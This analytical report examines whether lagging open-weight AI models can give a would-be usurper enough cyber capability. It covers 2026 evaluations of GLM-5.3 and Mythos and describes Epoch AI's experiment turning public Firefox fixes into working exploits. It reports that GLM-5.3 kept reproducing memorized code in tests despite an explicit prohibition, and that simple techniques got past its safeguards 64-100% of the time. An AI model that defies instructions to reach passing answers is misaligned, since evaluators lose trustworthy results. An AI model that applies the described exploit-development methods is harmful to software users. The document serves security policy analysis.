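# Domains Where Attack Is Cheaper Than Defense, and Whether an Older AI Model Is Enough for the Attacker

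## What "offense-dominant" and "lagging" mean

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war, describes the resources an attacker needs, relative to a defender, to reach a given chance of success. Scholars first applied it to armies trying to capture territory, and later to cyberattacks too. It is also useful for thinking about AI, because AI models can help both attackers and defenders, and the two sides do not always have the same models. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, mostly run on computers that their developers control, so the developers can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. Developers have no such control over open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that make a model work), change them and run the model without supervision. The best open-weight models are lagging models, meaning that they can do roughly what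 frontier models could do some months earlier.

A usurper is a person or small group trying to take or keep power illegitimately. For example, a dozen dismissed army officers might want to stop an elected government from taking office, using a downloaded model on rented servers. The ministries, election offices and armed forces opposing them all use frontier models, which do everything the officers' model does, do it better, and had those abilities months earlier. The officers' model may still be enough, either because attack takes so much less effort than defense or because their task needs only a fixed level of skill, which the model already has. In the second case, the quality of the government's models makes no difference.

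### Putting a number on the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, give the concept a mathematical form. Let A be what the attacker invests, D what the defender invests, and S some measure of how well the attack goes, for instance the area of land taken, or just 1 for success and 0 for failure. A function F then gives the success the attacker can expect for any pair of investments:

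E[S] = F(A, D)

Investment can be measured in money or in capability, such as the number of armored divisions. A better AI model increases the capability each dollar buys. So if investment is measured in capability, a usurper with a lagging model has a smaller A than one who spends the same money on a frontier model.

From F comes a ratio. Fix a level of success S*, take the defender's investment as given, and find the smallest investment that gets the attacker to S*:

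R(D) = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

A larger R means an easier attack. If a government spends $100 million guarding something and an attacker can break in with $1 million, R is 100. The domain is offense-dominant, meaning the defender must spend much more than the attacker to stop the attack. If an older model makes each of the attacker's dollars worth half as much, the attacker needs $2 million and still wins. The same lag can be decisive where R is low. If R is one third, an attacker must already outspend the defender three to one, and the older model raises that to six to one, which the attacker may well be unable to afford.

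Garfinkel and Dafoe define the balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so there is no single R for "cyber" or for "AI". Breaking into one ministry's mail, for example, is a different objective from shutting down a power grid. Garfinkel and Dafoe also object that earlier writers often gave the balance as one fixed number. A fixed number implies that if $3 million in attack just beats $1 million in defense, then $6 million just beats $2 million, which is often false.

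Their example is a country that builds a wall along its border. If the wall covers half the border, the attacker goes around it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is worth far more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line covered part of its eastern border but not its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited this gap in 1940. Gap exploitation means attacking the points that the defender has left uncovered. Defensive saturation means that the defender has covered so much that few gaps remain.

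In a simple model of an invasion, increasing both sides' forces equally helps the attacker at first and then the defender. The attacker can strike at ten points along a front, and each side can fit at most one unit of troops at each point. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force there, and it loses twice as many troops as it meets. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its troops at as few points as possible. With one unit each, the attacker sends its whole unit to one point, meets 0.1 units, loses 0.2, and gets 0.8 through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units get through, and with four, 0.8 do. With five, the defender has half a unit at every point, so overcoming it would use up a full unit, and nothing gets through.

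When both sides grow stronger at the same pace, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of undiscovered software flaws. Progress in AI can act like extra investment on both sides, so it may hurt defenders for a while before it helps them. We can't tell from the theory how long the harmful period would last.

Saturation also requires that a defender who fully covers a point can stop the attack there, and that covering every point is possible in practice. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship under missile attack can ever meet the second condition, because its own defensive missiles would interfere with each other, though they think swarms of defending drones might meet it. Even with the best model, the government in the example still needs someone to update the old software in every district election office, and the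 officers need only one office that was missed.

### Why abilities spread while the leader stays ahead

Training a program to sort ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The cost fell because chips do more calculations per dollar and better training methods need fewer calculations for the same result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from this fall in cost and describes two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, for the biggest spender as much as for anyone else.

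When a dangerous ability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance, the company with the largest budget gets it first. Later, a middling company can afford to train a model with the same ability, and eventually a single person can. By then the largest company has moved well beyond it. This delay gives defenders a head start, a period in which they have an ability that attackers lack.

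This account first assumes that everyone trains their own model, an assumption Pilz and colleagues later relax. A developer that publishes its model's parameters gives the ability to everyone at once, including people who could never have paid for the training, and cannot take it back. The officers then need money only to run the model.

Many tasks have a performance ceiling, a level beyond which improvement brings little or nothing. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bank with the world's best digit reader gains almost nothing over a bank with a twenty-year-old one. Once the leader is near such a ceiling, the performance effect can improve its results only slightly, while the access effect keeps raising everyone else toward the same level. The leader may still be six months ahead, but that lead no longer gives it a useful advantage on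 the task.

Pilz and colleagues expect better models to protect defenders in some domains. Their main example is software, where a stronger model can find flaws before weaker models do, so the owner can repair them. They also see promise in automatic detection of disinformation. Even near a performance ceiling, a rich defender can run more and faster copies of a model than a poor attacker can. Pilz and colleagues are much less hopeful about biology, where a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker model. Unlike repairing a software flaw, which removes the attacker's opening, finding a cure is a separate problem and possibly a harder one than making the poison. Near the ceiling, the defender has little advantage in skill, so the outcome depends largely on whether the domain itself favors attack.

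They also raise a legal difficulty. A defensive model may need to enter sensitive networks, or read private messages to catch attempts at manipulation. A government that wants to stay within the law must first determine whether this is allowed, which the usurper doesn't have to do, so the defenders lose some of their head start.

The paper's curves are conceptual, and their slopes are not based on data. They show the direction of change, but its rate would have to be measured.

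### Climbing a fence and playing chess

In a threshold task, the attacker succeeds once they reach a fixed level of skill, however strong the defender's model is. For example, a burglar who can climb two meters can get over a two-meter garden fence, even if the homeowner is a champion climber.

In chess, by contrast, only the difference in skill between the two players matters. A good club player loses to a grandmaster nearly every time, and would keep losing after ten years of improvement if the grandmaster had improved as much. Even a small lead in such a contest can bring a disproportionately large gain. Pilz and colleagues give commercial examples, including automated trading, where a tiny advantage in speed lets one firm take the profit.

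A usurper with a lagging model is at a disadvantage in a contest for as long as the lag lasts. In a threshold task, though, the usurper only has to wait until some open-weight model is good enough, and further progress at the frontier after that doesn't make the attack any harder.

The owner can build a higher fence, so the threshold in a threshold task is fixed only until somebody changes the defenses. Even the best model in the world therefore makes the government safer only if the government uses it to build better defenses during its head start.

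Real attacks usually involve both fixed defenses and defenses that respond to what the attacker does, though the distinction is rough. An attacker who enters a ministry's network through an old, unpatched flaw faces a mostly fixed defense. One who stays there for weeks while the ministry's own models search for intruders faces a mostly responsive one.

### How many months behind

How long the officers would have to wait depends on the size of the lag. Several groups measured it during 2026, most of them for hacking.

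The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and looked for the earlier closed models that did about as well.

The 4 and the 7 come from different tests. One was a set of 70 short tasks. A data analyst with little security knowledge could solve the easiest, while the hardest, of which there were only eight, were for experts with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

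The other test used simulated computer networks. One was a corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and, AISI estimates, would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the later steps or the ability to carry out a long plan. Because the test used few networks, AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one.

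These networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The figures are therefore a reasonable guide to how soon an open-weight model can break into a neglected system, but a poor guide to how it would do against a ministry that is looking for intruders. All models would presumably do worse against active defenders, and whether older ones would fall further behind is unknown.

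One run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one run with Opus. If a task needs only one success and failures carry no penalty, cheap repetition makes up for part of the lag. Repetition would help much less against a defender who notices failed attempts.

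*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from a comparable US body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), likewise rates the model as equal to Opus 4.6 in hacking skill. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 on June 16, a lag of about four months. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 as on par with GPT-5.2 in overall ability. The American company OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so the lag in overall ability is about six months.

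To compare models across many tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model i gets an ability θ and each task j a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results.

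One of the tests behind the hacking score gives a model a known flaw in the Chrome browser, together with the official repair, and records how far the model gets toward a working attack. The model doesn't have to find an unknown flaw or get past a defender. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available to selected defenders in April, earned 57%. So a model "four months behind" had well under half the score of the best one, because the frontier had advanced sharply in the meantime. Lag in months measures how long an attacker must wait, but it is a poor measure of the gap between the two sides on a given day, and that gap decides a contest.

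When AISI published, it cautioned that open-weight models might or might not repeat that April jump. By September they nearly had, with Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured it for the research group Epoch AI, using a hacking score that Epoch AI calculates from about fifteen public tests. Most of the tests concern building exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a break-in. GLM-5.3 scored 160, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, which puts it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March, at 157, and GPT-5.5 of April, at 162, and a little below Mythos Preview, at 165. The best closed models had by then reached 171. Some of these scores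 rest on only a few tests, so differences of two or three points mean little.

Part of the difference between the 4-month lag in July and the 6-to-7-month lag in October probably comes from how each was measured, not from a widening gap. AISI counts back from the day an open-weight model came out, while Epoch seems to count back from the day of its analysis, when GLM-5.3 had already been public for some weeks. A lag counted from the day of analysis grows daily until the next open-weight release shortens it.

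In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag in general ability both ways. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights were released on November 4, 2026. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index of general ability, finds a similar average lag of four months since January 2026; it had earlier reported three. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became publicly available and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A government with early access would therefore have a longer head start than these figures.

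The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and found open-weight models about 5.7 months behind the best ones. Lyptus measures ability by how long the tasks would take a human, and since 2024 the length that the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months. An open-weight model is thus about one doubling behind, and manages tasks roughly half as long. But when the researchers let one OpenAI model read and write five times as much text per task, its limit more than tripled, from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If open-weight models respond the same way, a usurper who can pay for the extra text could make up the whole lag against a defender who runs the better model on a small budget. The lag would return if the defender spent freely as well.

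These numbers don't carry over to persuasion or forged video, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. CAISI's scores show how much the gap between models depends on the skill tested. On hard high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 got 98.6% right, compared with 97.1% for Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.8 and 100% for GPT-5.5. All three models scored at or near the maximum, and the months between them no longer made a difference on those problems.

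## Finding unknown software flaws before attackers do

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. No fix exists, so even a ministry that updates every machine on time is vulnerable to anyone who has found the flaw. Once the maintainers find and fix it, the attacker can no longer use it against machines that have installed the update. Attackers and defenders are therefore searching the same code for the same flaws, and the attacker benefits only from those the defenders have missed.

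Pilz and colleagues hoped that a head start would protect defenders in software. In 2026, defenders had a head start of a little under five months.

### April to August 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but kept it off the market (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). According to Fasano and colleagues, it was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits entirely on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

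There seems to be no public count of how many of those flaws the maintainers had repaired before attackers got a comparable model. That number would matter more than the 10,000, because a discovery protects nobody until someone confirms that the flaw is real, writes a repair that breaks nothing else, and publishes it. Confirming flaws can take a lot of work. The paper behind CyberGym, a test of AI models' skill with software flaws, reports 759 crashes, each a possible sign of a flaw, from which people sorting by hand confirmed 9 zero-days, according to noze (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. That is about 84 crashes to examine for each real discovery. Newer models presumably raise fewer false alarms, but a volunteer who maintains a small library can't examine many.

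The defenders' lead was also less complete than the restricted release suggests. Axios (2026) noted in June, in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such a model, and the security firm Aisle said its own system beat Mythos in several tests. A rich attacker with skilled staff could presumably do the same. The restriction mostly kept attackers from searching a lot of code without experts, which is what a dozen dismissed officers would need to do.

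On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because it considered the model so good at hacking, and gave access only to selected security partners during that time, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in late August anyone could download all 320 billion parameters, under a license that permits almost any use. Anthropic and OpenAI still require organizations to register before using their strongest hacking models.

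*Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (SC Media, 2026) reports that Z.ai used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, in 269 software projects. The projects included operating systems, browser engines and network protocols, and some of the flaws were about 40 years old. These results suggest that the Glasswing defenders, who had Mythos, had left many flaws unfound, since a slightly weaker model should otherwise have found little that was new. The results don't prove this, because the defenders may not have searched the same projects, or may already have reported some of the same flaws.

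### How close GLM-5.3 came

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview at building exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates are 12% and 14%, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. Defenders had more or less lost their head start on this skill.

Government testers also rated GLM-5.3 highly. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's finding of September 17 that it was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute rated the model's ability to develop exploits at more than twice its predecessor's. Fasano and colleagues also found that the model's safeguards against misuse were weak.

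But building an exploit starts from a flaw that somebody has already found. In ExploitBench, a standard test, the model receives a vulnerability and must develop the attack, as CAISI explains. CyberGym also consists of known flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on it, beating Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5. High scores on these tests are good evidence that a model can attack unpatched machines, but weaker evidence that it can find zero-days.

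The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on something closer to a whole attack, using 13 simulated scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out interdependent steps, and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed three of the scenarios at least once each. Succeeding once in several attempts is a lenient standard, but it suits an attacker who can retry without being noticed. Irregular had recorded no stronger result for an open-weight model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026).

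Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and had GLM-5.3 look for them. Code the model had memorized played a part in about 80% of the successful runs the researchers reviewed. Sometimes it gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already worked out. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw as a change, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were in the original, so the test probably overstates GLM-5.3's ability to find zero-days. It may overstate this ability most for a government's private software, which the model has never seen. Irregular had observed the same behavior in closed models, so the problem also affects measurements of the defenders' models.

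### A small model of the search

Garfinkel and Dafoe claimed that growing investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. The model below illustrates how this works for software flaws. It is much simpler than theirs, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a program has N flaws. A defender who puts in search effort d finds each flaw with probability 1 − e^(−d), where e is about 2.718. Effort has diminishing returns, since the defender finds 63% of the flaws on average at d = 1 and 86% at d = 2. An attacker who puts in the same effort with a lagging model finds each flaw with probability 1 − e^(−kd), where k is below 1 and represents the model's lag. If k is 0.5, the attacker finds as many flaws in an hour, on average, as the defender would in half an hour.

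The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. If the two searches are independent of each other, the expected number of these private finds is

N(1 − e^(−kd))e^(−d)

The part in parentheses grows with effort, because the attacker finds more. The last factor shrinks, because the defender misses less. With 50 flaws and k = 0.5, the results are:

| Search effort d | Share the defender finds | Share the attacker finds | Expected private finds | Chance of at least one |
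|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 2.2 | 90% |
| 0.81 | 56% | 33% | 7.4 | 99.97% |
| 2 | 86% | 63% | 4.3 | 99% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 92% | 0.31 | 27% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 98% | 0.016 | 1.6% |

Up to d = 0.81, better tools on both sides increase the number of flaws that only the attacker has found. Beyond that point, the attacker keeps finding more flaws, but the defender has already found a growing share of them.

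The lag makes little difference here. If the attacker had a model as good as the defender's (k = 1), its chance of at least one private find at d = 5 would rise only from 27% to 29%. At d = 0.81, the better model would raise its expected private finds from 7.4 to 12.3, but the attacker was already almost certain to have one with the older model, and one may be all it needs. In this calculation, the defender is safe when it has found nearly all the flaws. Having a better model than the attacker helps it reach that point but otherwise adds little safety.

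The amount of software also matters. With 5,000 flaws instead of 50, the attacker has an 81% chance of at least one private find even at d = 8. The software that a government depends on surely has more than 50 flaws.

The model leaves out several things, most of which make the defender's position worse:

- Programmers keep writing new code, so the supply of flaws never runs out. A defender can limit this by searching new code before releasing it.
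- A flaw that the defender has found counts as closed everywhere, when in practice many machines go without the fix for weeks or years. The time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines is the patch gap. Chmura predicted in April that Mythos would lead to more attacks on flaws of this kind, which are known but unpatched.
- All flaws are equally hard to find. In reality a flaw that is ten times harder than the rest would still be, at d = 8, about where the others were at d = 0.8, which is close to the attacker's best point. On the other hand, an older model may be unable to find the hardest flaws at all, and that would help the defender.
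- A private find is not yet a break-in. The attacker must still build an exploit and get it to a machine that matters.

Nobody has measured d for real software. If the supply of flaws were fixed and people searched at a steady rate, new discoveries would become rarer as the flaws ran out. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, instead describes an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities that will take a long time to level off. Part of the rise must come from people searching harder, but the rise and Z.ai's findings in August together suggest that most software is far from the bottom rows of the table.

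### What AI changes for each side

Scholars have argued for decades over whether hacking favors attackers, and most have leaned toward yes without reaching a consensus. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI might change each one. Lohn found that AI strengthens some of the arguments, weakens others and leaves some unchanged.

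People use "balance" to mean different things, such as the money each side spends, the damage done, or the influence a weak state gains over a strong one. Even the money is hard to measure. Lohn mentions estimates of the cost of an offensive operation that differ by a factor of a million, so any value of R for hacking is little more than a guess.

Lohn's list of attackers' advantages includes needing only one success, choosing whom and when to strike, and facing less bureaucracy than defenders, who must also keep their systems running reliably. But defenders design the networks they fight on, can watch what happens there, and outnumber the attackers. Their greater numbers should help a lot with zero-days, because one maintainer's repair can protect everyone who uses the program. Even a small organization that can't afford skilled defenders benefits, as long as somebody there installs the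 update.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more worried. Its paper *Tipping the Scales* (2025) acknowledges that AI had until then mostly helped defenders, by letting them automate work on a large scale, but gives three reasons this might change.

The first is cost. The strongest models need a lot of computing power, so defenders may be unable to afford to run them on everything they own, while an attacker pays only for the part it wants to attack. In the small model, suppose the defender spreads its effort evenly over ten programs, while the attacker spends the same total on just one. At d = 0.5 per program, concentrating this way raises the attacker's private finds in that program from about 7 of the 50 flaws to about 28. At d = 5 it brings almost nothing, because the defender has left only a third of a flaw, on average, for the attacker to find.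 The cost argument is therefore strong while defenders have covered little, which still seems to be the case. Defenders could afford to search widely enough to make the 10,000 discoveries of Project Glasswing, but this doesn't show that they could afford to search everything.

CNAS's second reason is that AI could come to carry out entire attacks without people. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many experts expected cyberattacks to play a decisive part, but their role was modest. A sophisticated attack took months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which made it hard to have one ready on the right day. Someone attempting a coup has the same problem, perhaps worse, because a coup may depend on a few hours that nobody can fix far in advance. GLM-5.3's three scenarios out of 13 suggest that an open-weight model can now do part of this work, but not yet that anyone could rely on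 it at a particular time.

Finally, AI models are unreliable, and attackers can tolerate that more easily than defenders. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach correct answers, even though the researchers had explicitly forbidden it. The officers might not care about such behavior. A ministry that lets a model like this change its pension payment software has a great deal to lose, so it will want people to check the changes, which will use up some of its head start.

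### Lambert on an open Mythos

Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, argued in early October that Project Glasswing's head start was probably unnecessary. If Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, Lambert wrote, the world would have been more or less fine. Break-ins would have increased faster than they already were, but without a sudden jump. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3, which had reached the same level of ability, had been public for more than a month with little visible effect. As of October 6, Blanco also knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model.

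Lambert was arguing against warnings like that of the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had also warned that the effects could be severe if such abilities spread. Lambert treats such warnings as a testable prediction that open-weight models would soon cripple the world's computer systems.

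A run of critical flaws in widely used software followed, including PHP2Shell, and people nicknamed the run "Black October". On October 30 Lambert largely stood by the claim but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert now thought "fine" undersold what was coming for anyone who hadn't expected turbulence, because the whole software industry would have to change how it works, at great expense. Lambert still sees a large difference between technology companies having to work very hard and public infrastructure failing. A flaw is also only one step in an attack. When Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build an exploit for Firefox, for example, the victim still had to visit the attacker's website.

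That last point is right, and the systems did keep running through September. The comparison with April is much weaker. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been searching critical software with Mythos for almost five months. If Mythos had been released openly, attackers would have had the same tool on the first day, before any of the flaws found in that search had been repaired. A quiet September is what one would expect if Lambert is right, but also if the head start gave defenders enough time to repair those flaws.

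The quiet is weak evidence. Victims can take months to discover a break-in, and an investigator may then have no way of telling which model helped, because someone who runs GLM-5.3 on rented servers leaves no record with Z.ai. Black October is also ambiguous. Many of the reports came with repairs, so a large number of them can mean that defenders are catching up.

Lambert asks about harm to society as a whole, but a usurper may need to cause very little of it. A dozen officers could break into one ministry's email, learn which generals are loyal, and have what they need without anyone outside noticing. An open Mythos could have met Lambert's standard and still given those officers the access they needed.

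### Saxe on wide access

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, goes further than Lambert. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, published on July 1, some weeks before GLM-5.3, Saxe (2026) argues that restricting strong models makes everyone less safe. In his view, defenders have more to gain from AI because they outnumber attackers, own far more computing hardware, and can check their software with AI before they release it. Attackers have less to gain because a skilled and well-funded team can already get into any organization it likes by traditional means. AI that helps deceive people had been around for years, and attackers had not used it to transform their methods. Serious attackers would use open-weight models anyway to avoid being watched, so restricting a closed model mostly takes it away from defenders.

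Saxe would also like American developers to release stronger open-weight models. Otherwise, much of the democratic world may end up running Chinese models with permission to execute commands on its servers. Saxe considers that a bigger danger than whatever attackers would gain from the American releases.

Project Glasswing gives some support to the claim about defenders. If its selected members could find 10,000 flaws, a larger group would probably have found more.

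But they found those flaws while attackers had nothing comparable to download. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone, with monitoring, as Saxe recommends for closed models, more defenders would have used it to look for flaws, but some attackers would have evaded the monitoring. Whether that would have been better depends on how many of the new defenders would have used it for repairs, and how quickly. Saxe also says that what matters is who adopts the new abilities, how, and how fast. Defenders' greater numbers help little if most of them are slow, and nothing in the record of 2026 so far shows that they are quick.

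The claim that attackers have little to gain is true mainly of strong attackers. An intelligence service with a hundred good hackers may get only a modest boost from GLM-5.3. The officers have no hackers, and an open-weight model would give them a skill they could otherwise buy only by letting outsiders in on the plot. Saxe knows that unmonitored models can help criminals. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, another of Saxe's essays, describes attackers managing teams of AI agents through every stage of a break-in, on private machines. This is consistent with wanting defenders to have the best tools, but less consistent with the July essay's assurance that the sky is not falling.

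Saxe's practical advice is sounder than the optimism, and it would apply even if Saxe were wrong about access. Saxe argues that stopping the spread of these abilities won't work, so defenders should use AI to fix the neglected weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, such as administrator pages open to the internet, accounts protected by a password alone, and old software with well-known flaws. A column in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also calls it an "unwinnable battle" to keep dangerous models from bad actors, and recommends that governments concentrate on securing their own systems and those of private companies. None of the weaknesses Saxe lists requires a zero-day to exploit. For example, an attacker who finds a district office still running last year's software can start from flaws that the maintainers have already fixed and publicly described.

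## An open-weight model against unpatched Firefox

A published fix protects the machines that install it, but it also shows everyone where the flaw was. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) lists the stages for its Chrome browser: someone finds the flaw and assesses it, a programmer fixes it, Google releases an update, and the user restarts the browser. With open-source software such as Firefox, the fix often becomes public when the programmer makes it, days or weeks before the user restarts. During this period, called the patch gap, an attacker can compare the code before and after the change to work out what was wrong, instead of searching the whole browser for a flaw.

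Security researchers call a flaw at this stage an N-day. Turning an N-day into an exploit used to be slow work for specialists. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that WannaCry, a worldwide attack in 2017, came 59 days after Microsoft's fix. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Defenders could use that time to update, and few attackers had the skill to write an exploit. If an open-weight model can do the specialists' work in a day or two, defenders lose both protections.

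### Six Firefox releases in six weeks

Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 can do this work (Ament, Edelman and Barry, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public source code before it ships them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). For each release, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 that version of the browser, a few simple tools, and the information that was public on release day. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't shipped yet, and gave it no further help. The model identified which changes concerned security and chose the flaws to use.

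The goal was a web page that reads a file from a visitor's computer and sends it to the attacker, even if the visitor never clicks anything. GLM-5.3 achieved this against all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. An attacker with the same access could copy saved passwords, or the cookies that keep a user logged in, and then use some online services as that person. About 200 million people use Firefox.

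The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for an attack, and the fastest success took 12. They spent about $1,000 on computing per release. Their whole study of Firefox cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from nothing would probably pay between those two figures for the first success and about $1,000 for each later one. If later releases were no harder, a group like the dismissed officers could keep an attack ready for every weekly release for about $52,000 a year.

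No provider, including Z.ai, blocked or refused the work. This fits Fasano and colleagues' finding that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

On the most recent versions, however, the public fixes gave GLM-5.3 only partial control of the browser, and Firefox's other protections still kept it away from the user's files. GLM-5.3 got past those protections with a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. For those versions, the experiment was partly a search for zero-days, and it doesn't show that published fixes are enough for an attack.

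Antipov (2026) writes in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla had been searching Firefox with advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI since February. Despite this head start, Mozilla had apparently missed the unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 found again in every attempt, by KIberblick's account. Epoch AI's researchers expect such attacks to be at least substantially more difficult now that the flaw is gone, though they hadn't tried them on the repaired version.

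Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about how open-weight models affect the overall balance between attack and defense. Their experiment couldn't settle that question, because it measured what an exploit costs the attacker but not what Mozilla must spend to prevent one or how often a target would visit the attacker's page.

### The attempt on Chrome

Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, and none succeeded. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since the attacks might succeed with better instructions or a more capable open-weight model. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, which early test results suggested might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Its weights are now public, so anyone can try the attacks again with it.

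It isn't clear why Chrome withstood the attacks. Update schedules alone can't explain the difference, because both browsers were on weekly schedules by the time of the experiment. Google has shipped weekly security updates since 2023 to reduce the patch gap, as SecurityWeek reports, while Mozilla announced a weekly schedule only in May 2026. Chrome may have more barriers for an attacker to cross, and chance may also have played a part. Without the one unpublished flaw, the latest versions of Firefox might have withstood the attacks too.

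A better model, internal to Anthropic, has built a working attack on Chrome in the laboratory, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (October 28, 2026). The attack requires only a single visit to a web page. Anthropic says the model needed little human help but doesn't break down what people did at each step. Anthropic had reported 62 Chrome flaws to Google, all of critical or high severity, and Google had fixed them by the October 20 release.

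GLM-5.3 could not get past Chrome's defenses in Epoch AI's tests, but a frontier model could. The lag between frontier and open-weight models protected the defenders in this case, because Anthropic and Google used the time to repair flaws before an open-weight model could exploit them. How long the protection lasts depends on whether the next open-weight models can find other ways to break in.

### Anthropic's test in June

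Xiao and colleagues, at Anthropic, ran a more controlled test in which each model worked on one fix at a time, from a set of 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the programs in web pages. For each fix, the model received the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It first had to make the unpatched copy crash, to show that it had located the flaw. It then had to build an exploit that reads a file the engine should not be able to reach.

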